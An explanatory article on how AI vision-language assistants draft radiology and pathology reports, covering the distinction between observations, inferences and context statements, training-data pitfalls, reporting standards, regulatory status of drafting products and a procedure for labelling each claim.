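# Separating what an AI assistant sees from what it infers in radiology and pathology reports

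## What a clinical image report says and how an assistant drafts one

In a clinical image report, a specialist doctor describes a medical image and explains what it means for the patient. Radiologists write these reports on X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. Pathologists write them on tissue, which they examine first by eye and then under a microscope. AI systems called vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can now draft either kind of report for the doctor to correct and sign. Below, "the assistant" means a model used in this way.

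A draft can mix statements that have very different support. An observation, such as "opacity in the right lower lung", can be confirmed or rejected by a qualified reader from the image alone. An inference, such as "pneumonia", is a conclusion that goes beyond what is visible. A context statement relies on something outside the current image, such as the patient's history or an earlier scan. Doctors also mix these, often for good reasons, and the assistant learns to write from their reports.

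### The parts of a report

A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant orders an imaging exam and gives a reason for it, and a radiologist reads the images and writes a report in reply. *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a patient guide reviewed by American radiology societies, describes the usual order of the sections. The report begins with the type of exam, the patient's history (in the guide's example, a 64-year-old man with a history of lung cancer and a new cough), any earlier scans used for comparison, and the technique. The findings section lists what the radiologist saw in each part of the body, normal or abnormal. The impression summarizes the most important findings, gives possible causes and recommends what to do next. One of the guide's sample impressions is "Right lower lobe pneumonia", with advice to repeat the X-ray in four to six weeks.

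The division between findings and impression only loosely matches the one between observations and inferences. Another of the guide's sample impressions, for example, begins with a "new nodule in the left lung". The nodule is an observation, but "new" is a context statement because only an earlier scan can support it.

Referring doctors want a report to describe the findings and explain what they mean. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, quotes a radiologist who learned in training that radiologists are paid for both their eyes and their brains, and that a complete report needs both. Brady also cites a 1995 survey of 100 referring doctors, most of whom preferred that a report on an abnormal chest X-ray describe the findings and suggest a diagnosis rather than give the diagnosis alone. Reports that leave out the interpretation have also long drawn complaints. In 1923 the Kentucky radiologist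 Charles Enfield wrote that a report without the meaning of its findings "tells much, yet almost nothing". An assistant that described gray patches without interpreting them would avoid overreaching, but its reports would be of little use.

Pathology reports are structured similarly. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, the gross description records the specimen's color, weight and size as seen with the naked eye. The microscopic description covers the stained cells: their type, their arrangement, how abnormal they look, and whether cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue. It may also include results of genetic and other laboratory tests, which can't be seen on the stained slide. The diagnosis combines all of this with relevant clinical information, so it is meant to draw on more than the slide. Some reports have no microscopic description, according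 to the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Pathology Report*, so their readers get the diagnosis without the microscopic findings behind it.

Patients read these reports too. The National Cancer Institute warns that pathology results often reach the patient's online portal at the same time as they reach the doctor, so a patient may read "carcinoma" before anyone has explained it.

### From "opacity" to "bacterial pneumonia"

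A patient comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and the chest X-ray shows a hazy, pale area in the right lower lung. A radiologist or an assistant might write these four things about it.

"Opacity in the right lower lung" is the weakest claim. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier and colleagues, 2024) defines an opacity as any nonspecific area of increased attenuation, meaning an area that weakens the X-ray beam more than its surroundings do. The term doesn't indicate a cause, and a second radiologist can agree or disagree with it from the image alone. Near-synonyms are less safe. The glossary reserves "ground-glass", which seems to fit anything hazy, for CT. It also lists "infiltrate" as obsolete, although doctors still use the word widely.

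"Consolidation" is still a descriptor and names no disease, but it involves more inference about the tissue. The glossary defines it as the replacement of air in the alveoli, the tiny air sacs of the lung, by fluid or other material. The X-ray shows only a pale area, which could also be a collapsed portion of lung or a large pool of fluid around the lung. Radiologists choose between these explanations using other signs in the image, such as the displaced boundaries between lobes that often accompany a collapse. A qualified reader can therefore still check "consolidation" by looking, but readers are less certain to agree. *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments* notes that even specialists in children's radiology may disagree about whether it is present.

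A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" is inferring an infection, which an X-ray does not show. Blood, fluid from a failing heart, or a piece of lung that has lost its blood supply can leave a similar patch. *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), a guideline from the American Thoracic Society, therefore requires clinical signs and symptoms plus confirmation on imaging for the standard diagnosis. The guideline pools 11 studies of 939 patients, with CT as the reference. Chest X-rays had a median sensitivity of 70% (the share of true cases they detected) and a median specificity of 55% (the share of patients without pneumonia they correctly cleared). All of these patients had CT for clinical reasons, which selects for difficult cases, so the figures probably understate how well X-rays perform in ordinary practice.

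"Bacterial pneumonia, given the fever" adds a type of germ and relies on a temperature reading. The wording at least shows the reason for the extra confidence, but the fever may not justify it. According to the same guideline, no available combination of clinical, imaging and laboratory features reliably separates bacterial from viral cases, and intensive testing fails to find any germ in more than half of patients hospitalized with pneumonia.

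In a more recent study, *Distinguishing Between Bacterial and Viral Community‐Acquired Pneumonia in Hospitalized Adults*, Strelkova, Yasneva and colleagues (2026) compared 100 bacterial with 300 viral cases from Russian hospitals; 290 of the viral patients had COVID-19. Consolidation was present in 72% of the bacterial cases and 45% of the viral ones. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, seeing consolidation would raise the probability of a bacterial cause only to about 62%. Disease on one side of the chest, as in the running example, pointed much more strongly to bacteria, and a statistical model that combined it with seven other predictors reached 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Those seven, which include chills, heart rate and blood counts but not fever, all come from outside the image. Because COVID-19 typically affects both lungs, these results help distinguish bacterial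 pneumonia from COVID-19 but provide rather little evidence about influenza.

### How the assistant turns an image into text

A typical vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the X-ray into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers that captures features such as brightness, edges and texture. A connecting layer translates these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the translated lists together with an instruction ("write the findings") and any patient history the hospital's software supplies.

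The model then writes the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the instruction and the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. If the draft so far reads "There is a right lower lobe", the model might give "opacity" a probability of 45%, "consolidation" 30% and "pneumonia" 20% (the numbers are invented). "Opacity" is an observation and "pneumonia" is an inference, but nothing in the procedure distinguishes between them. The probabilities also depend on the wording habits in the training reports. If radiologists at one hospital usually write "pneumonia" where those at another write "opacity", a model trained on the first hospital's reports will give "pneumonia" a higher probability, even if the two hospitals' patients are equally sick.

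Developers can shape these probabilities in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on general material and trains it further on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, here X-rays with radiologists' reports. In reinforcement learning, the model produces drafts, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more probable. In preference training, a person or a program picks the better of two drafts for the same input, and training shifts the model toward that draft.

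Many of the public examples of chest X-rays paired with reports come from a single collection, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with the reports that radiologists wrote during routine care. *CXR-LLaVA* is one model trained on this collection. Its developers gathered 592,580 frontal chest X-rays, but only the 217,699 from MIMIC-CXR came with written reports. The others had only labels for abnormalities, so every report the model could be trained on came from one hospital.

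Johnson and colleagues explain that the Boston radiologists could read a short summary of the patient's condition and the reason for the exam, and could compare the new X-ray with earlier scans. Before releasing the collection, the team removed the section of clinical information that the hospital's record system had inserted into each report. Some reports still contain a history that the radiologist dictated, but many confidently state "pneumonia" without the information that explained it. Supervised fine-tuning on the images and reports then pushes the model to do the same.

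*Beyond Report Imitation* (2026) observes that report generators typically treat the whole written report as if the paired image supported it. This assumption is especially weak in ultrasound, the paper's subject, because the report may summarize parts of the scan that the archived pictures leave out. Comparisons with earlier scans cause a similar problem. Radiologists write "unchanged" because they have looked at the previous scan, but *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) found that models trained without those scans also write such comparisons, even for patients with no earlier scan. In the extreme case, called a mirage, a model confidently describes an image it never received.

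Cleaning up the report text helps, but some statements that don't match the image remain. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), a physician checked 709 labeled findings derived from the training reports of CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans. Of these, 2.8% did not describe anything in the image, and in another 0.8% a hedged statement or an item from the patient's history had been marked as a "present" finding. These shares are small, but they cover only the errors left after the researchers had converted the report sentences into findings.

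Radiologists state most findings without a hedge, meaning a word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty, such as "likely" or "cannot be excluded". In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) examined 1,473 MIMIC-CXR reports containing 14,049 findings, which included both diagnoses and appearances. Only 2,066 findings, about 15%, carried a hedge. The rest were stated flatly, whether they described a pale patch or a disease. Radiologists also skip steps to keep reports short, and may write "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart that led them there. From such examples, a model learns to go straight from pixels to diagnosis. A model that imitates reports well will also state an appearance, such as "right lower lobe opacity", in the same grammar and tone as a diagnosis, such as "right lower lobe pneumonia".

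### What the reader can check

One remedy would be for the assistant to attach a degree of certainty to each statement. That helps only if the assistant has good calibration, which is agreement between stated certainty and how often the statement turns out true:

- Of 100 statements marked "80% certain", 80 prove true: the assistant is well calibrated at that level.
- Of 100 statements marked "80% certain", 60 prove true: the assistant is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

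An assistant can be well calibrated without being informative. If 30% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, an assistant that writes "30% chance of pneumonia" for every one of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor tell which patients have it. Measuring calibration also requires knowing which statements were true. Other radiologists can check "opacity" by looking at the image again, but doctors have no proven reference standard for "bacterial pneumonia" in children, according to *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*.

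The doctor who receives the report can check an observation by looking at the image. To judge an inference, the doctor has to weigh it against the examination, the blood tests and the course of the illness, which requires knowing what the inference was based on. If the fever turns out to be a charting error, the opacity is still there, but "pneumonia" becomes less likely and "bacterial, given the fever" loses its stated basis. A doctor who received only the words "right lower lobe pneumonia" cannot tell how much the error weakens the conclusion.

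A less obvious risk is counting the same evidence twice. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one in four patients with this cough has pneumonia (odds of 1 to 3), that a fever triples the odds, and that the opacity independently doubles them. Together, the fever and the opacity bring the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Now suppose the assistant has already used the fever to arrive at "pneumonia", but the doctor thinks the report is based on the image alone and counts the fever again. The odds become 6 to 1, or 86%.

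Hiding the history from whoever reads the image would prevent this, but it would make the reading somewhat less accurate. Brady cites a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read plain X-rays first without clinical information and then, five months later, with it. Their mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. The gain is modest, but a hospital would not want to lose it if clearer wording could deal with the double counting.

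The wording can also affect treatment. *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* suggests withholding antibiotics from outpatients with pneumonia who have no other illnesses and test positive for a respiratory virus, but it lists suspected bacterial infection as a reason to reconsider. If the draft contains the word "bacterial", the doctor needs to know whether the assistant based it on the image or on the fever in the chart.

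## What reporting standards and regulators require

Under professional standards, radiologists should already describe findings precisely, draw conclusions from them and explain their doubts, which shows much of the basis for a conclusion such as "bacterial". But they don't have to label each statement, and they can put a conclusion almost anywhere in the report. Regulators have focused mostly on what software is for, and much less on the wording of its output.

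### Three radiology standards

The main American text is the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025. The College describes it as guidance, not a legal standard of care. British radiologists follow the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), and the European Society of Radiology's *Good practice for radiological reporting* (2011) provides a framework for the rest of Europe.

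| | American College of Radiology | Royal College of Radiologists | European Society of Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Appropriate anatomic, pathologic and radiologic terms | Relevant findings, with room to explain incidental ones; no lists of irrelevant negatives | Precise imaging terms, with size, site and density; no loose terms such as "shadowing" |
| Conclusion | A specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of candidates) when appropriate | A direct answer to the clinical question, with a single or differential diagnosis | A precise diagnosis when possible, or a ranked differential |
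| Certainty | No rule on wording; note anything that may limit the exam's sensitivity or specificity | Explain the uncertainty or rank the differential | Explain the evidence for and against each suggested diagnosis |
| Information from outside the image | Relevant clinical information and comparison with earlier exams | Clinical details, preferably in the referring doctor's own words; how other results could change the interpretation | A summary of the referral; the date of any earlier exam, or its absence if relevant |

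The European guideline comes closest to separating observation from inference. It lists them as different skills, with "observational" skill meaning recognizing an abnormality and "image analysis" meaning relating it to the disease that caused it. For the patient with a cough and a fever, the radiologist would put the opacity, its size and its edges in the findings. The conclusion could use the fever, because the Society wants it to take clinical and laboratory information into account. If the radiologist suggested both pneumonia and a collapsed lobe, the report should explain the evidence for and against each. A doctor who later learned that the fever was a charting error could then see what evidence remained for each diagnosis.

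The Society also suggests naming the image that best shows an abnormality, such as "series 2, image 12". This is a simple form of grounding, which means that a statement depends on the image.

The British standards deal with context in more detail. Radiologists should say where and how results from outside imaging might change the interpretation. They should avoid blanket phrases such as "clinical correlation advised", which don't specify what other evidence the referring doctor should consider or why. The Royal College recommends including the referring doctor's text because missing or misleading details can lead to a wrong interpretation, and a later reviewer may need to see what the radiologist was told.

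These requirements don't guarantee that a report will separate description from diagnosis. The American wording allows "pathologic" terms in the findings, so a disease process may appear there. Both colleges also let short reports omit a separate conclusion, and the Royal College gives X-rays as an example. Several drafting products target chest X-rays, so the reports they draft may combine description and diagnosis in a single paragraph. The European Society warns that many referring doctors don't read the whole text and that some will read only the conclusion. In a longer report, those doctors would miss the basis of a diagnosis if an assistant explained it only in the findings.

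The American College of Radiology defines interpretation in a passage about non-physician staff. Under its definition, a statement is an interpretation because of its content and the thinking that produced it, whether it appears in the findings, the impression or elsewhere in the record. Even a draft that only the radiologist sees can count. Technologists may pass on observations from scans they helped acquire, as a sonographer does on a worksheet, but they should not interpret them. The passage is about people, so it doesn't settle the status of an AI draft. Its reasoning still applies to the design of one, because a developer can't turn "pneumonia" into an observation by printing it under "Findings".

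### Vocabularies that separate appearance from conclusion

Controlled vocabularies help separate observation from inference through their choice of words. The Fleischner Society's glossary, for example, includes the neutral "opacity" and the more interpretive "consolidation". Its 2008 edition gave many terms two definitions, one for pathology and one for X-rays and CT. In pathology, consolidation meant the replacement of air in the lung. On an image, it meant a uniform increase in density that hides the edges of the vessels and airway walls. A second reader can check the image for the hidden edges, from which radiologists infer that the air has been replaced.

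Breast imaging goes further by attaching a number to the conclusion. Under BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for breast reports, a radiologist first describes a mass with terms from fixed lists. Its shape may be oval, round or irregular, and its margin may be, for example, circumscribed (sharply defined) or spiculated (with lines radiating from it). The radiologist then assigns an assessment category, and the categories for possible cancers correspond to ranges of risk:

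| BI-RADS category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more |

"Irregular mass with a spiculated margin" is an observation and "category 5" is an inference, and a colleague can disagree with either one separately. The ranges also let a clinic check its calibration. If only 60 of every 100 masses in category 5 were cancer, the clinic's radiologists would be overconfident by at least 35 percentage points. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images or earlier ones before deciding, and category 6 means a biopsy has already proved cancer, so neither expresses a degree of suspicion. An assistant can't work out category 6 from the mammogram because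 it depends on the biopsy result.

LI-RADS, a related system for liver imaging, uses "observation" to mean any area of the image that looks different from the liver around it. The area may be a tumor, a harmless variation in blood flow, or an artifact of the scan, so calling it a "lesion" would prejudge the matter. The radiologist then looks for defined features. For example, a 25 mm observation in a patient with cirrhosis is classified as LR-5, "definitely" hepatocellular carcinoma (the most common cancer that starts in the liver), if it turns brighter than the surrounding liver soon after an injection of contrast dye and later turns darker than it. Doctors can treat on that basis without a biopsy.

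The cirrhosis is essential to that conclusion. LI-RADS applies only to people at high risk of this cancer, so the same images from someone with a healthy liver would get no LI-RADS category. Another of the system's features, rapid growth, requires an earlier scan. "LR-5" therefore depends on the chart as well as the image, although it looks like a reading of the image alone. An assistant that assigned it without knowing the patient's history would be breaking the category's rules, even if the patient turned out to have cancer.

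Such systems cover only part of radiology. Someone reading a chest X-ray for pneumonia generally has no scale that ties descriptors to a stated risk. The European Society of Radiology argued in *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* (2018) that standard terminology prevents ambiguity, but acknowledged in *ESR Paper on Structured Reporting in Radiology* (2023) that structured reporting was still not widely used in routine practice. A developer who trains an assistant on ordinary reports will therefore be using mostly free text.

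### Pathology checklists and cytology categories

Pathologists rely heavily on checklists to report cancer. The College of American Pathologists publishes protocols that pair each required item with an answer on its own line. The International Collaboration on Cancer Reporting (ICCR) publishes international datasets that separate core items, which every report should include, from optional ones. A report can satisfy such a checklist without any free-text description of the cells, so it may no longer separate microscopic description from diagnosis.

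The items appear in the same format, one below another, but they differ in what supports them. In a report on a 23 mm breast cancer, the size is a measurement that another pathologist can repeat. The grade is a conclusion based on a formula. The pathologist gives scores of 1 to 3 for how well the cells form tubules, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing, and a total of 6 or 7 means grade 2. The tumor stage also follows from a rule, which assigns pT2 to tumors larger than 20 mm and up to 50 mm that have not grown into the chest wall or skin. An item about treatment before surgery comes from the chart.

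Developers of an assistant can use a simple program to check conclusions that follow from a rule. The program can recompute the grade from the three scores, or check the stage against the recorded size, and flag a mismatch. This would not show that the scores were right, but it would leave the pathologist with less to verify by eye.

For cancer cells inside small vessels, the American protocols usually offer the choices "present", "not identified" and "cannot be determined". "Not identified" is a weaker claim than "absent", which is appropriate because the pathologist has examined only some thin slices of the tumor. ICCR datasets commonly let the pathologist record that no clinical information came with the specimen, so the reader knows that the diagnosis could not have used any.

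Cytologists, who examine loose cells rather than slices of tissue, use categories with a stated risk of malignancy. The best-known example is the Bethesda system for thyroid needle samples. Its 2023 edition gives average risks of about 4% for "benign", 22% for "atypia of undetermined significance", 30% for "follicular neoplasm", 74% for "suspicious for malignancy" and 97% for "malignant". A "nondiagnostic" sample carries a risk of about 13%. These figures are useful defaults, but they come largely from patients who had surgery. Surgeons remove only a minority of nodules with benign cytology, usually those that raised concern for another reason, so 4% may be too high for a typical patient in that category. An assistant that quoted such a figure would be describing groups of earlier patients, and a laboratory would have to check whether its own patients resemble them.

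### Hedging and honest uncertainty

Where no category system exists, radiologists have to express their doubt in words, and they also face pressure to commit to a diagnosis. According to *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026), the Royal College's 2018 standards called for a likely diagnosis in 100% of reports that described an abnormality. McCoubrie, a radiologist, accepts that most and perhaps all studies leave some uncertainty, because radiological reasoning is probabilistic. McCoubrie objects to hedging, defined in the article, in an earlier author's words, as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment".

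This is narrower than the usual meaning of a hedge. "Likely" always counts as a hedge in the broad sense, but it is hedging in McCoubrie's sense only if the radiologist uses it to dodge a judgment. Consider two invented reports on the running example:

- "Right basal opacity. Infection cannot be excluded. Clinical correlation advised."
- "Right lower lobe consolidation, probably pneumonia given the reported fever. Collapse is less likely because the boundary between the lobes is in its normal position."

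Both leave room for error, but the first would be true of many patients. The second ranks the possibilities and supports one judgment with the image and the other with the chart, which gives the doctor something to act on or dispute. Radiologists may use wording like the first to protect themselves, but McCoubrie cites evidence that it doesn't shield them from liability.

An AI assistant can learn phrases that doctors use to protect themselves from lawsuits, even though it can't be sued itself. When it writes "cannot be excluded", the phrase may reflect real ambiguity in the image or just how often it appeared in the training reports. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone, so the distinction between evasion and honest doubt is harder to apply to software than to a colleague.

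McCoubrie describes four constructive ways to express uncertainty. Radiologists can use a standard list of certainty terms, use a grading system such as BI-RADS, take the case to a meeting of several specialties, or explain the doubt in free text in the conclusion. Few departments use standard lists, grading systems cover few conditions, and meetings have time for only so many cases. McCoubrie prefers free text, phrased much as the radiologist would put it to the referring doctor in person. This suits an experienced radiologist who can answer follow-up questions, but it works less well for an AI assistant, because the assistant can easily generate fluent explanations and free text is hard to audit for calibration.

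Style advice can work against marking whether a statement reports something seen or something inferred. McCoubrie passes on a recommendation to cut "terms of perception" such as "is noted" and "there is", which lengthen a report without informing anyone. Cutting them loses little, since radiologists write "there is" as readily before an inference ("there is pneumonia") as before an observation ("there is an opacity"). But there is pressure to keep reports short, and doctors would resist a scheme that added a long explanation to every line, even one meant to help them.

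### How US regulators treat drafting software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts image-analysis software by its intended use. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks or otherwise draws attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software also assesses disease, for example by giving its type or severity, or the likelihood that a lump is cancer.

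The distinction loosely resembles the one between observation and inference. In *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the trade outlet Imaging Technology News reported the clearance of a CADe product that finds and locates four groups of abnormalities. These include nodules and consolidation, and the latter is already partly an inference. The product is built on a foundation model, which is a model trained broadly enough to serve as the base for many tasks. Using a foundation model therefore doesn't put a product outside the existing categories. Drafting software is harder to place because a single paragraph can include a detected opacity, a diagnosis of pneumonia and a mention of the patient's fever.

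No drafting product of this kind appears to have received FDA clearance by the start of December 2026. Several have a breakthrough device designation, which the agency grants to devices that may improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The designation gives a company closer contact with FDA staff and priority review, but it doesn't allow the company to market the product.

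Cognita Chest X-Ray received the first reported FDA Breakthrough Device designation for a generative model in radiology, according to *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026). Mosaic Clinical Technologies, the company behind Cognita, describes it as a vision-language model that drafts results for a physician to review.

Aidoc followed in June 2026 with First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reported that Aidoc is working on drafts that cover more than 100 findings. According to a news story reposted in the *Daily News Clip* (2026), the designation applies when First Read detects and describes four life-threatening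 findings, so a buyer can't assume that it covers every sentence in the draft.

Harrison.ai announced its FDA breakthrough designation in November 2026. The company's software takes in the current image, earlier images and their reports, and the patient's clinical history, so its drafts can contain all three kinds of statement. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the product is for investigational use only, and just 16% of devices with a breakthrough designation have received marketing authorization. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time. In the company's internal tests on 14 types of finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. These results suggest that drafts could save time and catch errors, but neither figure measures how often a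 draft stated something false or presented a detail from the history as if it were visible in the image.

The legal position of the underlying models is less clear. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, describes imaging foundation models with a "holistic output" as not currently regulated by the FDA for patient care and not marketed for it in the United States. The FDA must still have some authority over such products, since it is granting device designations to some of them. Mosaic has asked the agency to clarify which models it regulates. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*, the company argues that a vision-language model designed and sold for diagnostic image analysis is a medical device even if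 the customer trains it further before use. Mosaic has its own product in the FDA's process, so it would benefit if competitors had to follow the same route.

HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, takes findings from image-analysis models that the radiology practice has chosen and places them in each radiologist's existing template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). In principle, this makes it easier to trace a finding to the model that produced it. But a template's default sentence can remain in the final report even when it is wrong for the patient, a risk McCoubrie notes for human reporters.

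South Korea's regulator has gone further than those in the United States. In June 2026, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 medical device (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*).

### Professional guidance on AI drafts

Professional bodies in Britain, the United States and South Korea issued guidance relevant to AI-drafted reports in 2025 and 2026. The British and American documents don't require an assistant to label statements as observations or inferences, and the published summaries of the Korean statement mention no such rule.

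The Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 standards say that a report should clearly identify AI-generated content, and that a named human author must review, verify and approve it. Readers can then see who wrote a sentence, but not what evidence supports it. "Right lower lobe opacity" and "bacterial pneumonia" would carry the same AI label, and once the radiologist had approved both, readers couldn't tell from the label which one needed more thought.

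Under the same standards, radiologists should also not use structured or AI-generated formats to imply scrutiny that has not taken place. An assistant can produce "no rib fracture" as easily as any other phrase, and readers give such phrases weight. McCoubrie cites a survey in which half of referring doctors believed that the radiologist might not have looked at a feature if the report didn't mention it. A long list of normal structures could therefore reassure a doctor about bones that neither the software nor the radiologist had properly examined.

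The American College of Radiology's governing council approved the AI parameter at its 2026 annual meeting, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). The College recommends extra oversight for vision-language models that the FDA does not regulate, and wants only people who can judge the accuracy of an AI output to use it. It encourages manufacturers to disclose confidence scores, where regulation allows, and to provide "inference transparency". In the parameter, as in computing generally, "inference" means running a trained model on new input, so the College is asking manufacturers to disclose which images or text the model used. A radiologist would then know that the software had access to the fever, but not whether the fever was the reason it wrote "bacterial".

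The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's 2025 position statement, *Artificial intelligence driven drafting of chest x ray reports*, addresses whether doctors should use such drafts at all. Twenty specialists tried a drafting tool on 60 chest X-rays and then answered a survey in several rounds. According to a summary by the blogger jryoungw, *AI-based report generation*, they reached positive consensus on only two points, both about health screening: the tool was reliable enough, and hospitals with radiologists could appropriately use it if a radiologist validated each report. The panel reached no such agreement for emergency rooms, intensive care or the other settings. The sample was small and the software may have improved since, but the pattern makes sense because most people at a screening visit are healthy, while an emergency patient's X-ray often needs to be read together with symptoms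 and test results.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, is the most technical of the recent texts. It covers software that analyzes images before a radiologist reads them. Under the draft, radiologists would have to verify any report written by a language model. The software would have to mark the region of each abnormality it detected, list the abnormalities it had checked for, and give its sensitivity and specificity for each. The list would help with the problem of implied scrutiny because a radiologist could see, for example, that the software had not checked for rib fractures.

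The draft also specifies that the software send its results as text, and its examples include "consolidation", "infarct" and "fracture". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood, so the term is a conclusion about cause, but the software would send it in the same data field as the more descriptive "consolidation". The College's preferred file format for this text can link a finding to a measurement and to a marked region of the image. Developers could use those links to show which statements have a visible basis, although the College doesn't propose this.

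## Sorting each statement by what supports it

Neither the professional standards nor the regulators require a label on each statement, so a developer or buyer who wants labels has to define them. The procedure below sorts the claims in a finished draft by what could prove each one wrong, regardless of which section a claim appears in or how confidently it is worded.

### The procedure

1. Split each sentence into single claims. "New opacity in the right lower lung" makes two: that there is an opacity, and that it wasn't there before.
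2. Imagine a qualified reader who has the current image and nothing else. If that reader could confirm or reject the claim by looking or measuring, label it an observation.
3. If the claim reports something from another source, such as a symptom or an earlier scan, label it a context statement and note the source.
4. If the claim is a conclusion that outside facts could overturn while the image stayed the same, label it an inference. List the observations and context statements behind it. If the draft contains none, flag the claim for the radiologist.

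A statement labeled an observation can still be false, because the label means only that a reader can check the statement. For ultrasound, a reader can check it only against the saved images, and *Beyond Report Imitation* uses the same standard.

Reports have to be split into smaller claims for sorting than for scoring by software. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for comparing reports one finding at a time, treats "sigmoid diverticulitis with pericolic stranding" as a single finding. For sorting, it has to be two claims, because the stranding (streaky fat around the bowel) is visible on the scan, while diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall) is a conclusion.

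When it's unclear what supports a claim, a developer can run the assistant without the patient's history and then with it, and see which words change. Harrison.ai did this with one chest X-ray in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Given only the image, three general-purpose models diagnosed pneumonia or COVID-19. Given the history as well, two of them switched to metastases (cancer that has spread to the lungs), while the third, GPT-5.4, stayed with pneumonia. Harrison.ai's own model named metastases both times. Harrison.ai chose this single case to promote its product, but the X-ray was identical in both runs, so the image can't explain why two models changed their diagnosis.

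The history itself should stay a context statement. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) instructs a language model to use the history to frame the clinical question and the interpretation, but never to treat it as an imaging finding.

### Words that name a cause

"Infiltrate" means that something has seeped into the lung, though it seems to describe a shadow. Radiopaedia's *Pulmonary infiltrates* calls the term imprecise and discourages its general use. In AuntMinnie's *Studies critique radiologists reports in chest x ray knee MRI*, the pediatric pulmonologist Harlan Patterson says the word "is really just saying 'shadow.'" A radiologist quoted in the same article says that doctors who ask whether a patient has an infiltrate are asking about pneumonia. So the reader may take as an inference what the writer meant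 as an observation.

It is easier to agree that a report mentions an infiltrate than that an X-ray shows one. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, annotators read reports, and "infiltrate" was among the labels they agreed on most, while "pneumonia/infection" was not. *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children* reports that readers of X-rays have disagreed most about "infiltrates". The simplest fix is to replace the word with "opacity" or "pneumonia", whichever the image and the rest of the draft support, and then label the replacement.

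"Edema" means excess fluid in the tissue. The X-ray shows hazy or line-like opacities, which can be caused by fluid or by other things, so the opacities are the observation and "pulmonary edema" is an inference from them.

Other terms imply something about time. Bankier and colleagues define bronchiectasis as irreversible widening of the airways, and recommend "bronchial dilatation" unless the condition is known to be chronic. One scan can show a wide airway, but showing that it has stayed wide usually requires an earlier scan or the patient's history.

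### Negatives, measurements and comparisons

"No pleural effusion" can mean that the X-ray shows no fluid around the lung, or that the patient has none. A second reader can check the claim about the X-ray, so it is an observation. The claim about the patient is an inference, and its strength depends on how reliably this kind of X-ray reveals fluid. Brady lists "no evidence of" among phrases that make a report less certain and often less useful, and suspects that "identified" does the same in "no fracture identified". But these phrases help with sorting because they limit the claim to the image. "No pneumonia" is an inference however the radiologist words it.

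A structure that a report doesn't mention can still be abnormal. Even a statement that a finding is absent may be written out of habit. In the chest CT collection CT-RATE, 59% of the sentences in the validation reports appear word for word in at least 50 training reports, according to *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*.

A measurement is an observation if another reader can repeat it. Calling a heart "enlarged" also means comparing the measurement with a norm. Radiologists commonly report an enlarged heart, or "cardiomegaly", when the heart takes up more than half the width of the chest, but that rule assumes a standard film with the X-ray beam entering from behind. A bedside film, with the beam entering from the front, magnifies the heart. "Cardiomegaly" is therefore an observation only if the reader knows how the technologist took the film.

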